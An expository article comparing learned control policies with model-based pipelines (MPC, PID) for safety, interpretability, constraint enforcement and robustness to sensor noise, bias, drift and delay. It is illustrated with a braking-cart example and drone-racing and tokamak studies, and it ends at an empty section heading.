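# Safety and oversight of learned policies that act on live sensor data

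## Policies, sensors and the pipelines they replace

A learned policy is a trained function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions many times a second. It is a kind of controller, the part of a machine that sets what the motors, valves or brakes do next. Windmills and steam engines had controllers too. For most of their history, an engineer chose the control rule and could explain each part of it. With a learned policy, the engineer designs the training instead, and the resulting rule is a large set of numerical weights that nobody chose one by one. Most questions about the safety and oversight of learned policies arise from this difference.

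The main alternative to a learned policy is a *fixed utility pipeline*, a controller that estimates the state of the world, predicts the results of candidate actions and picks the best one according to a fixed, written objective. Both kinds of controller operate in the same loop of sensing and acting.

### The control loop

A cart is rolling towards a wall at 2 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². Stopping from speed v under constant braking a takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the cart needs at least 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m. A range finder on its nose measures the distance to the wall. A controller reads that distance and sets the motor or the brakes 20 times a second. It must bring the cart to rest within 0.2 m of the wall without touching it.

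Every command changes the cart's speed, which changes the distance the range finder measures next. Engineers call this a closed loop. An open-loop controller would plan the whole manoeuvre beforehand (coast to 0.6 m, then brake fully) and carry it out without checking the sensor. The cart would stop 0.1 m short of the wall if the brakes performed as specified. If they are wet and deliver only 3 m/s², the cart needs 0.67 m to stop and hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. A closed-loop controller that began braking earlier and more gently would detect that the speed was falling too slowly and brake harder.

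*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes feedback of this kind as converting some forms of uncertainty into an error that the controller can observe. But feedback cannot help a cart whose brakes are already fully on, and a correction that is too strong or too late can destabilise the control loop.

### States, observations and return

The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next. For the cart, that is its distance from the wall and its speed. The *observation* is what the sensors measure at one moment, here a single noisy distance. An *action* is the controller's output, which can be anything from a motor torque to a high-level task decision (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). The *policy*, usually written π, is the function that maps what the system has observed to its next action.

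Training also needs a score for each step, called the *reward*. The sum of the rewards over a run is the *return*. Suppose the cart starts 2 m from the wall and the reward is −0.01 for every step, +1 for coming to rest within 0.2 m of the wall and −10 for touching it. A cart that coasts for 14 steps and brakes fully for 10 stops 0.1 m short, with a return of 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. A cart that never brakes hits the wall after 20 steps, with a return of −10 − 0.2 = −10.2.

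Since noise and chance make runs differ, the objective is an average over them:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the expected value over all the runs that policy π might produce, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1, this is the expected sum of rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a smaller value, where γ = 0.95 at ten steps a second corresponds to looking about 2 seconds ahead.

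The expectation matters for safety because, under the objective as written, a policy that sometimes crashes can score higher than one that never does. Suppose a policy drives the fast run above but hits the wall once in a thousand runs. Its J, with γ = 1, is about 0.75. A gentler policy that brakes evenly from the start takes 38 steps and never hits anything, but scores 0.62.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of a policy acting in an environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and action a, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Murphy explains that control engineers use different terms for the same set-up. They call the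 environment the "plant" and the policy the "controller", and they minimise cost instead of maximising reward.

Real sensors rarely measure the full state. If the range finder reads 0.6 m, a cart moving at 2 m/s can stop with 0.1 m to spare, but one moving at 2.4 m/s needs 0.72 m and can't stop in time. The two carts need different actions even though the observation is the same. Theorists call such a problem a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. Murphy's example is a camera image of a door, which could match many places in a building.

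The latest observation no longer suffices, so a good policy has to draw on the past. For example, two successive readings are enough to work out the cart's speed. In general, the right summary of the past is a *belief state*, which gives a probability for every possible true state based on everything observed and done so far. In principle, a policy can act optimally on it. Murphy calls computing it exactly "wildly intractable" for most problems, so designers approximate it with a running estimate of the state, or simply use the last few observations and actions as input. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the complete history may not be enough. A wet patch in front of the wall does not affect the range readings until the cart brakes on it.

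### Inside a fixed utility pipeline

A pipeline deals with the same loop by splitting it into parts that an engineer writes separately.

The first is the *estimator*, which turns readings into an estimate of the state. It alternates between predicting and correcting. Say the last estimate put the cart at 1.00 m, closing at 2 m/s. A twentieth of a second later it should be at 0.90 m, but the range finder reads 0.94 m. If the prediction and the sensor are equally reliable, the new estimate is their average, 0.92 m. The Kalman filter, the best-known version, weights the prediction and the reading by the known sizes of their errors. For a linear system whose noise fits the filter's assumptions, no other linear estimator has a smaller mean squared error.

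The second part is a *model*, which predicts the state one step ahead for any action. For the cart, school mechanics gives the prediction that over a step of length Δt, braking at b reduces the speed by bΔt, and the distance shrinks by vΔt − ½bΔt². The third part is the *written cost*, such as the squared distance from a mark 0.1 m short of the wall plus a small penalty for harsh braking.

The last part is an *optimiser*, which searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. In *model predictive control* (MPC), the most common form of such a pipeline, it solves this problem afresh at every step:

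minimise over u₀, …, uₙ₋₁:  ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + V(xₙ)

subject to:  x₀ = the current state estimate;  xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ);  xₖ ∈ X;  uₖ ∈ U;  xₙ ∈ X′

The u's are the planned actions, and the x's are the states that the model f predicts for them. ℓ is the cost of one step, and V is a final cost that represents everything beyond the last step n. X is the set of permitted states (distance above zero), U is the set of permitted actions (braking no harder than 4 m/s²), and X′ is the set of states in which a plan may end. The controller carries out only u₀, then takes a new reading, shifts the window forward by one step and solves again. This repetition makes the method a feedback controller.

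The cart example shows the purpose of X′. If the optimiser plans only four steps (0.2 s) ahead, a cart moving at 2 m/s covers 0.4 m in that time. A collision therefore enters the prediction only once the wall is 0.4 m away, but the cart needs 0.5 m to stop. A longer window prevents this, as does requiring every plan to end in a state from which the cart can still stop, with a final distance to the wall of at least v²/8. Recursive feasibility, as Reiter and colleagues call it, means that the controller should not manoeuvre itself into a position where its optimisation problem has no solution. If that happens anyway, or the solver runs out of time, the machine needs a fallback chosen in advance, commonly braking or repeating the previous command.

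Strictly speaking, MPC also defines a policy, since it maps estimates to actions. That policy is not *learned*, because people wrote down the model and cost function that determine it.

### Simple feedback rules

Most controllers in the world do none of this. The workhorse is the *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) controller, which has no model and looks no distance ahead. It takes the error e, the gap between where a quantity should be and where it is, and computes

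u = K_P·e + K_I·∫e dt + K_D·de/dt

with three gains K that an engineer tunes. The proportional term acts on the present error. Alone, it would pull the cart to its mark like a spring, and a frictionless cart would shoot past the mark faster than it set out. The derivative term acts on the error's trend and works like a damper. The integral term accumulates past error, so it can supply the steady push that a robot needs on a slope, where a proportional controller would settle below the speed set for it.

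The formula has no term for the wall or the limit of the brakes. Suppose K_P = K_D = 4 and K_I = 0, and the cart is moving at 2 m/s, 0.6 m from the wall and 0.5 m from its target. The command is 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 2 = −6 m/s², but the brakes can supply only 4 m/s² of deceleration. Engineers handle such limits with additions around the formula, which make up a large part of a modern PID controller.

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control goes back to Nicolas Minorsky's 1922 work on automatic ship steering. Hägglund and Guzmán (2024), in *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, say it accounts for more than 90% of industrial control solutions. They are advocates of PID, but it also ranked first in a 2018 survey reported by Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) in *Industry engagement with control research*. The survey polled an international committee of control specialists,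 most of them with careers in industry. Of the 66 who answered, 91% said PID had high practical impact, compared with 64% for estimation and filtering and 62% for model predictive control (MPC). Refineries and paper mills ran MPC online, while commercial aircraft still used PID loops whose gains change with flight conditions, partly because newer methods take so long to certify.

PID and MPC are usually used together. Hägglund and Guzmán want MPC to optimise at the top and pass set-points down to PID loops that handle the fast dynamics, and *Physical AI* describes a similar stack in robots. A learned policy can go in at any level of the stack. If it proposes waypoints, the planner and controllers below can still check and reject them, but if it sets motor torques directly, little remains downstream to correct a mistake.

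### How training produces a policy

*Reinforcement learning* finds a policy by trial and error. It starts with a neural network whose weights θ are more or less arbitrary, lets the network drive, and records each observation, action and reward. From one start-to-end run, or *rollout*, little follows. Over many, the algorithm can estimate which actions tended to precede high returns, and it shifts the weights to make those actions more likely. Then it collects new rollouts with the changed policy and repeats. In one large family of methods the direction of the shift is

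∇J(θ) ∝ E[Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

where Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and the second factor is the change in weights that raises the probability of a. Often a second network, the critic, learns to estimate Q. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm of this kind, also limits how far a single update can move the policy, since a drastic one can wreck the training.

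In the first rollouts, the cart sometimes brakes at once and stops far from the wall, and it often hits the wall. The collision penalty is so large that braking near the wall soon becomes more probable, and the time penalty then moves the braking point closer to the wall, towards 0.5 m. If training goes well, the network's outputs come to match the formula v²/(2a), which it was never given, at the speeds and distances that occurred in training.

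Engineers usually freeze the weights once training ends. The learned policy then controls the cart by passing the last few range readings through the network and sending the resulting number to the brakes. Given the same readings, the pipeline would estimate distance and speed, test braking plans on its model and compare their scores. The policy does no such search at run time. Any model of the cart was used earlier, during training, to simulate the rollouts.

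In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) find that the successes of reinforcement learning have two things in common. The policy interacts extensively with the real environment or a faithful simulator, and the environment changes little afterwards. Their example is a policy that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. It learned entirely in simulation and then raced with no further updates.

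*Imitation learning* doesn't use a reward. People demonstrate the task, usually by steering the robot themselves, and training adjusts the network until its actions match theirs on the recorded observations. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes this as a shift from maximising reward to replicating an expert. If the driver always starts braking gently at 1.1 m, the policy will too, even if a harder stop would save time. It would copy the driver's bad habits just as readily.

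Imitation learning and reinforcement learning combine well. In *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), a teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning, and a student that receives different observations then learns by imitating it. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics as a whole to settle on large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation, the order in which developers already train language models.

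### Learned policies on live data in 2026

Learned policies have run cooling plants, shaped the plasma in fusion experiments and driven robotaxis through large cities, but most working robots are still of an older kind. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, count around 5 million industrial robots in use, mostly single-purpose machines repeating one task, alongside newer systems that pick goods in warehouses or patrol oil refineries on four legs. About 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024, and around 82,000 are projected for 2026. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics trains the whole-body controller of its humanoid Digit in simulation and has placed the robot with the logistics company GXO and the manufacturer Schaeffler. GXO also plans to take up to 1,000 humanoids from another maker, Apptronik,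 over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Robots have long learned to walk in simulation, and they now also learn to align gears and connect cables that way, writes Docca (2026) in *Practice Makes Precise*. Working in homes remains harder. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that robots from the company Figure completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Rachman and colleagues calculate that even a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements.

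## How a learned policy differs from a fixed utility pipeline

An engineer investigating a machine's mistake has to trace the command that caused it. In a fixed utility pipeline, that command is calculated using the objective. A learned policy is trained using a reward as its objective, but the deployed software normally contains the trained network without the reward.

This division has exceptions, since some learned controllers search over plans at run time and some fixed pipelines don't. In *explicit MPC*, which Reiter and colleagues describe, engineers solve the optimisation in advance for every state and store the result as a set of linear rules, each covering a region of states. This works only for small problems. As with a learned policy, the objective is absent at run time, but the stored rules solve a problem that a person wrote down. A trained network only approximates a solution,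 and it is hard to find where the approximation is bad.

### Explaining an action and enforcing a limit

Suppose the cart has a slightly stricter task. It must stay at least 0.2 m from the wall and stop no more than 0.4 m from it. Rolling at 2 m/s, it brakes fully at 0.7 m from the wall, and the pipeline's log records why. One more step of coasting would have brought the cart to 0.6 m. It needs 0.5 m to stop, so it would have ended up 0.1 m from the wall, and the clearance constraint ruled out every plan that began with that step.

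For the learned policy, the log holds the last few range readings and the command. An engineer can change the readings slightly and watch how the command changes, but this shows only how the policy behaves, not why. The critic, a second network that estimates future return during training, helps a little if the developers kept it. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) plots a critic's estimates for positions in front of a drone-racing gate. The values were high near the best path and low near the gate's edges. They show what training favoured, but the critic doesn't choose the commands.

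The pipeline's explanation is also limited, because it takes the state estimate and the model for granted. Reiter and colleagues point out that if the model is itself a neural network, engineers may no longer be able to interpret its predicted states.

The two designs also treat a hard limit differently. The pipeline requires every predicted state to keep the clearance, however much time a violation would save. Ordinary reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty from the score instead, which is why the fast policy that occasionally hit the wall could outscore the gentle one. If breaking the clearance now carries the same penalty as a collision did, one violation lowers the score as much as 1,100 steps do. A larger penalty raises that number, but saving enough steps can still outweigh a violation.

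Some specialised training methods cap expected violations or restrict available actions. Reiter and colleagues say the resulting policies still tend to be either too conservative or liable to break the limit. Developers can also add a safety filter that checks each command the policy produces.

### Changing a requirement

Suppose the site's safety manager raises the required clearance, c, from 0.2 m to 0.5 m. In the pipeline, an engineer changes only the value of c. The constraint keeps every predicted distance at c or more, each plan must end at a distance of at least c + v²/8, and the target mark is at c + 0.1 m. From the next step on, a cart moving at 2 m/s starts braking by the time it is 1.0 m away, instead of 0.7 m.

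Nothing in the policy's weights corresponds to the clearance c. The developers can retrain with a new reward, but then they have to repeat their tests because the new weights may also change the policy's behavior in other ways. If they had expected the change, they could have trained a policy that takes the clearance as an extra input, using a different value in each simulated run. An operator could then enter 0.5 m, but the network has only learned to respond to that input, and nothing guarantees that it will respond correctly.

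Or they can leave the policy unchanged and add a filter that brakes whenever the distance falls to 0.5 + v²/8. The cart will stop at the new line, but the policy will still command it towards the old one.

For this cart, one can also simply subtract 0.3 m from every range reading before it reaches the network, which makes the cart stop 0.3 m earlier. This works because a range reading is a single number with an obvious meaning, so the same adjustment isn't possible for a camera image.

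Racing drones show the same contrast. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes six networks used at one competition, each with its own balance of speed and safety, so changing the balance meant switching networks. Each network was named after its best time for two laps, from M16 (about 16 seconds) to the cautious M23, which succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights. *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a model predictive controller with a virtual tunnel that the drone had to stay inside. The team could change the tunnel's width between test runs without retuning anything.

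### Proving a property

If the cart's model is right and it starts with a valid plan, its pipeline provably never breaks the clearance. A valid plan keeps the clearance throughout and ends in a state from which the cart can still stop in time. After the cart carries out the first action, the rest of the plan is still valid. Adding one step of full braking brings it back to full length and keeps it valid, because braking from a state in which the cart can stop in time leads to another such state. The optimiser therefore has at least one valid plan at the next step, and by the same argument at every later one.

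Krinner and colleagues used this kind of argument for their drone, with every plan ending on a precomputed loop through the centres of the gates. For real flights, however, they replaced the tunnel's hard walls with a steep penalty for leaving it, because a fast solver may fail to find a solution under hard constraints and a small model error near the boundary can carry the drone across it. They judged that this made no practical difference to safety, but the proof covers a slightly different controller from the one that flew.

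A neural network has no plan that could be extended in this way. The cart's policy takes only a few numbers as input, so an engineer could check it on a fine grid of distances and speeds. Such a check is infeasible when the input is camera images. Reiter and colleagues rate the stability theory for MPC as strong and for reinforcement learning as minor, and they find learned policies hardly predictable outside their training distribution.

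The network does offer one better guarantee, on computing time. It performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so engineers can put a tight bound on that time, whereas a nonlinear MPC solver's time often has no bound.

### How pipelines fail

The pipeline's advantages depend on people writing its parts correctly. In the wet-brake example, the brakes deliver 3 m/s² while the model assumes 4. With a required clearance of 0.5 m, the cart starts braking 1.0 m from the wall, needs 0.67 m to stop, and ends up 0.33 m away. The plan that started the braking satisfied the constraint in the model, but one step later no valid plan exists and the fallback can only keep braking. If an estimator places the cart 0.1 m farther from the wall than it really is, the cart also stops too close, and the log may show no violation.

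The optimiser can also miss a good plan. Suppose a cart that can steer has a pillar in its way. The solver starts with a plan that passes on the left and improves it by small changes. Passing on the right may be much shorter, but every gradual change towards that route leads through the pillar. Reiter and colleagues note that derivative-based solvers generally converge to a local optimum, so they need a good starting guess. Engineers can guarantee the global optimum only for convex problems, such as MPC with a linear model and a quadratic cost.

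Model predictive control (MPC) sometimes finds its solution too late. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (Dao, Nguyen and Le, 2026) measured how long MPC took to produce each command and replayed those delays in a simulated four-rotor drone. The delays ended the flights of three of the four MPC configurations with timings from a desktop computer, and of all four with timings from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Limiting the solver to 100 iterations per step eliminated the missed deadlines.

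*Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah, 2025) argues for optimisation-based controllers but acknowledges that constraints may be imperfect and costs may penalise the wrong things too heavily or too lightly. A fixed pipeline can exploit such errors just as a learned policy exploits a bad reward. For example, the standard reward in the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant for testing controllers, penalises energy use and wear but does not reward reaching the required output. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) found that this reward encourages inaction. An MPC minimising the same cost would also favour inaction.

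### The drone-racing comparison

Drone racing tests controllers at the limit of what the motors can do, where a small error causes a crash. Song and colleagues published a comparison of optimal control and reinforcement learning in *Science Robotics* in 2023. Later work still builds on the paper's explanation, though its lap times are now mainly of historical interest.

They tested two forms of MPC. In *trajectory tracking*, a planner spends hours computing the fastest possible flight in advance, and MPC then follows it moment by moment. In *contouring control*, MPC receives a path without a timetable and trades progress along the path against deviation from it. The learned policy had no path at all. Its reward at each step was

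rₖ = ‖g − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖g − pₖ‖ − 0.01‖ωₖ‖

where g is the centre of the next gate, p is the drone's position and ω is its rate of rotation. The first two terms measure how much closer the drone has come to the gate. Finishing earned a further 10, and a collision cost 10.

All three methods used the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them in that model with randomised thrust and drag, in a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. The simulated tests started from 50 random positions. The table gives average lap times and success rates.

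| Test | Trajectory tracking (MPC) | Contouring control (MPC) | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

In the simple simulator, model predictive control (MPC) was faster than the learned policy on the runs it finished. It crashed on the real drone partly because the experimenters flew it so aggressively. Earlier teams had flown trajectory tracking at 6.12 s a lap with a 100% success rate by holding some thrust in reserve, and contouring control at 5.8 s a lap after tuning it by hand.

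To explain the gap, Song and colleagues first trained a policy on the same tracking cost that MPC minimised. The policy tracked the trajectory less accurately than MPC, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. They then used the same learning algorithm to train one policy for tracking and another for progress towards the gates. In the realistic simulator, the progress policy passed every gate and the tracking policy failed. They concluded that reinforcement learning had done better than MPC because "it optimizes a better objective".

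An optimiser that has to finish within a hundredth of a second needs a smooth cost function and a short time window. Racing through gates offers neither, so engineers give the optimiser a path or trajectory to follow instead, which becomes a poor guide once the real drone departs from the model. Training a policy needs only sampled scores and can take minutes. If this explanation is right, the policy's advantage and its opacity both come from moving the optimisation out of the control loop.

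A year later, Krinner and colleagues flew an improved pipeline on the same track. Their controller averaged 5.38 s in real flights without a crash, while the policy averaged 5.35 s with an 85% success rate. The averages cover ten test runs, though, and a controller that crashed in a quarter of its runs would still complete ten without a crash about one time in eighteen. Krinner and colleagues had replaced close path-following with the tunnel, added aerodynamic terms fitted to flight data, and tuned the controller on lap time over 600 simulated episodes. The pipeline caught up partly through trial and error on the real goal, which fits Song and colleagues' explanation rather well. Krinner and colleagues say their approach took considerable engineering effort compared with reinforcement learning.

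Some earlier results in which learned policies outperformed classical controllers now look less secure. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) found that published comparisons often gave the learned policy a clearer objective, more relevant training data and more advance information about the trajectory. When they equalized these conditions and automatically tuned a classical feedback controller on the policy's reward, the gap shrank a great deal. The classical controller settled closer to its target, while the policy recovered faster from a disturbance. Tuning also matters when comparing only classical controllers. When Dao and colleagues compared four of them and picked each one's settings from twelve candidates, one moved from last place to first.

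Learned policies have done very well in races. In April 2025, Bahnam and colleagues' drone, using a single onboard camera, won a competition in Abu Dhabi, beating three human world champions in a knockout tournament. A small network sent commands to the motors 500 times a second, but its input came from a state estimator built around a model of the drone, so half of the system was a pipeline. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the strongest demonstrated approach to control at the limit of handling, ahead of both human experts and the best MPC. The victories over humans are clear, but Krinner and colleagues' result makes the claim about MPC doubtful.

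Outside racing, MPC has often outperformed reinforcement learning. Reiter and colleagues list 17 practical comparisons, five of them with real-world experiments, in settings from power systems to greenhouses. Where the model was known, MPC did better in most comparisons, though the difference in cost was below 4% in two studies and 16% in a third. Reinforcement learning did better in some settings with poor models, but the MPC used there lacked the robust techniques designed to handle such models.

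### Combining the two

The most conservative hybrid uses learning to find settings and leaves the control loop to a simple rule. On the Industrial Benchmark, Gu and colleagues corrected the reward, then trained 50 policies from scratch with each of three algorithms. With the most successful algorithm, some runs solved the task and others got stuck, depending on the random starting weights. The best policy found good values for two settings that the PID controller didn't adjust. The engineers held those values constant and retuned the PID controller around them. The hybrid scored −203.46, against −204.92 for the best learned policy and −291.56 for PID alone (closer to zero is better). The final system doesn't run a network, so it is as easy to understand as any other PID loop.

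Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, keep a network in use but let it set only the operating recipe of a simulated chemical reactor. It chooses 14 quantities, such as temperature set-points, the slope of the feed rate and PID gains. An operator can read each one and restrict it to a range that experts consider safe. The recipes broke no process limits in 50 test batches and finished over an hour faster on average than a manual recipe. When policies controlled the reactor directly, only 58 of the 288 trained completed every batch, and the best broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it visited. The recipe method discourages violations through penalties in training, so the test results don't guarantee that it will always stay within the limits.

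A second family of methods keeps MPC and uses reinforcement learning to adjust its parameters. Banker and Mesbah (2025), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Model-based Control*, recommend this over training a neural-network policy because the model, cost and constraints remain separate parts that people can inspect. Brandner, Gros and Lucia (2025), in *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control*, add that such a controller behaves sensibly before any training and has far fewer parameters to learn, but every training step requires solving an optimisation problem. The controller's plans and predictions can still be logged, but whether its hard limits stay fixed depends on what the developers allow learning to change. For example, if learning may adjust c, the cart's clearance is no longer fixed.

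Learning can also supply the final cost V, which accounts for everything after the planning window. With a window of four steps, a cart coasting at 2 m/s from 1.0 m would reach 0.6 m, too close to stop at the 0.5 m line. A value function learned from many simulated runs can assign a high cost to that end state, so the optimiser chooses a plan that brakes in time without needing a longer window. The model and the limits inside the window remain as the engineer wrote them, but the cart's safety after the window depends on a learned estimate, unless the engineer also keeps the rule that every plan must end in a state from which the cart can stop in time.

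*Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) goes furthest towards a learned policy. At every step, a neural network reads the observation and outputs the coefficients of a quadratic cost, which MPC minimises using a physical model of the drone. The controller matched ordinary reinforcement learning in real drone racing at up to 21 m/s, and succeeded more often when the drone's mass or inertia changed. It keeps the pipeline's model, motor limits and replanning, but not its fixed written objective. An engineer can see which cost a plan minimised, but not why the network produced that cost.

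## Sensor faults, delay and hidden state

Learned policies and pipelines both act on sensor readings, which can go wrong in several ways. The cart's range finder may jitter, read consistently too far, drift as it warms up, stop working or report late. It also can't measure whether the floor is wet. A pipeline uses a separate part, the estimator, to handle these problems. In a learned policy, the weights that choose the action also have to compensate for bad readings, and they do this best for the kinds of fault that occurred in training.

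### Noise, bias and drift

*Noise* is error that varies from reading to reading and averages out to zero. If the range finder has a typical error of 1 cm, a speed calculated from two successive readings, taken 0.05 s apart, has a typical error of 0.28 m/s. A cart moving at 2 m/s whose speed is estimated as 2.28 m/s brakes 0.15 m too early. Fitting a straight line through the last five readings cuts the typical error to about 0.06 m/s, but gives the cart's speed 0.1 s ago. If the cart is braking fully, it has slowed by another 0.4 m/s since then.

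A Kalman filter avoids most of this lag because its prediction already includes the braking command. A policy can learn a similar compromise if it receives several past readings and commands. But its weights suit the noise it was trained on, while an engineer can adapt the filter to a noisier sensor by changing one number.

Averaging does not remove *bias*, a constant offset, such as in a range finder that always reads 0.1 m too far. Neither an estimator nor a policy can correct the offset from that sensor's readings alone.

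Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of sensor bias on a simulated tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Their policy had to hold the plasma's stored energy at 270 MJ. When they added 50 MJ to the measurement, the policy cut the heating until the reading returned to about 273 MJ, so the true energy was about 223 MJ. Choi and colleagues take this response as evidence that the policy uses feedback and hasn't just memorised settings. That seems right, but the energy still ended up 17% below its target, and a PID loop with an integral term would have made the same mistake. To remove a bias, an estimator needs a second source of information. For a distance sensor, this could be another range finder or a floor mark at a known distance.

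*Drift* is a bias that changes slowly. A range reading that drifts outwards by 1 cm/s looks exactly like a reading from a cart moving 1 cm/s slower, so only an independent measurement of speed or position can reveal the drift.

Training on ordinary noise doesn't prepare a policy for drift. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, taught a humanoid robot a 43-second Japanese festival dance. The first policies were trained in simulation with only zero-mean noise. On the real robot, they relied on a drifting estimate of its position, and the robot followed the estimate sideways and fell. Shehata then added drift to the simulation, and the next policy learned to rely less on that estimate. Its simulation score dropped from 40.3 to 35.4 because it no longer tracked its position as closely, but it gave the first sustained performance without a safety rope. A higher simulation score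 therefore didn't mean better performance on the real robot, though this evidence comes from one robot and one dance.

The harm from a sensor fault also depends on what the readings are used to estimate. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) describes a network, intended for nuclear plants, that estimates conditions where instruments cannot be placed. When its inputs drifted by up to 10% of their range, its pressure estimates were off by as much as 11%, but its velocity errors stayed below 2%.

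### Checking readings against predictions

An estimator predicts each reading before it arrives, so it can measure how surprising the reading is. Engineers call the gap between the two the *innovation*, and compare it with the gap they would expect from ordinary errors:

d = |z − ẑ| / √(P + R)

Here z is the reading, ẑ is the predicted reading, P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. A common rule is to reject any reading for which d exceeds 3.

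In the earlier example, the estimator predicted 0.90 m and the range finder read 0.94 m. If both have a typical error of 1 cm, then d is 4/1.41 = 2.8, and the estimator uses the reading. Suppose the range finder freezes at 0.90 m while the cart coasts at 2 m/s. The next prediction is 0.80 m, so d rises to 7. The estimator discards the reading and continues from its prediction alone. The estimate's uncertainty grows with every step, so the engineer has to decide how long the cart may drive like this before it must brake.

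A policy that maps readings straight to actions doesn't predict the next reading, so it has no prediction to compare with a frozen one. If a cart's distance sensor freezes as the cart approaches a wall, the policy receives a series of identical distances, just as it would if the cart were standing still. Unless training included frozen sensors, the policy may well fail to brake before the cart hits the wall.

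In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that controlled how fast the plasma rotated in DIII-D, a research tokamak in San Diego. Soon after the policy took over, the measured rotation spiked, which they attribute largely to diagnostic errors. The policy cut the power of one group of particle beams to slow the plasma, overshot, and then used microwave heating to bring the rotation back up. A prediction check might have caught the spike if the measured rotation changed faster than the plasma's rotation physically could.

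Developers can add such a check by running an estimator beside the policy, or by training a second network to predict the next readings. But a sudden offset of 4 cm passes the test above. If the estimator averages its prediction with the reading, the gap between the two then halves at every step until the estimate contains the whole error. A large gap also doesn't reveal its cause, because wet brakes make the predictions wrong even when the range finder is perfect.

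If engineers know that the sensor is at fault, they can use the gap between its readings and the expected ones to correct it. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) simulated a case where the relation between the true state and the measurements drifted while the physics stayed the same. Ordinary model predictive control (MPC) relied on the biased estimate and kept missing its target. A robust version stayed within its constraints but couldn't remove the bias. The proposed controller monitored a signal that rose after the drift began and triggered a limited update of the estimator's model.

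### Delay

An accurate reading can still be out of date. The cart moves at 2 m/s and needs 0.5 m to stop. If each range reading arrives 0.2 s late, the cart covers another 0.4 m before the controller receives it, so the controller has to start braking when the reading is 0.9 m. A policy trained without delay brakes when the reading is 0.5 m. By then the wall is 0.1 m away, and the cart hits it at 1.8 m/s.

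While the cart coasts, the delay has the same effect as a range finder that reads 0.4 m too far. This error shrinks as the cart slows down, unlike a bias, so subtracting a constant from the reading would make the cart stop too early.

If the age of a reading is known, an estimator can use its model to bring the reading up to date. Suppose a reading of 1.0 m is 0.2 s old. If the cart has been coasting, the wall is now 0.6 m away. If the cart has been braking fully since the measurement, it has covered 0.32 m and the wall is 0.68 m away. The estimator therefore has to store the commands sent during the delay.

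A learned policy needs the same information. The simulated tokamak task in *Praxist* (2026) delays noisy magnetic readings by one half-millisecond step and gives the policy two successive sets of readings, along with its previous 12 voltage commands. With inputs like these, a policy can learn to compensate for delays, but only ones similar to those in training. If the cart's policy was trained with a delay of 0.1 s and the actual delay is 0.2 s, the cart starts braking 0.3 m from the wall and hits it at about 1.3 m/s.

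Training with randomly varied delays helps, but it reduces performance somewhat. A policy that can't tell which delay it has must allow for the longest one and brake at 0.9 m every time, so it stops 0.4 m short of the wall when there is no delay. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list the lag between sensing and acting among the differences between simulators and real robots, and argue that policies should keep learning after release because of differences like this.

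### Facts that no sensor reports

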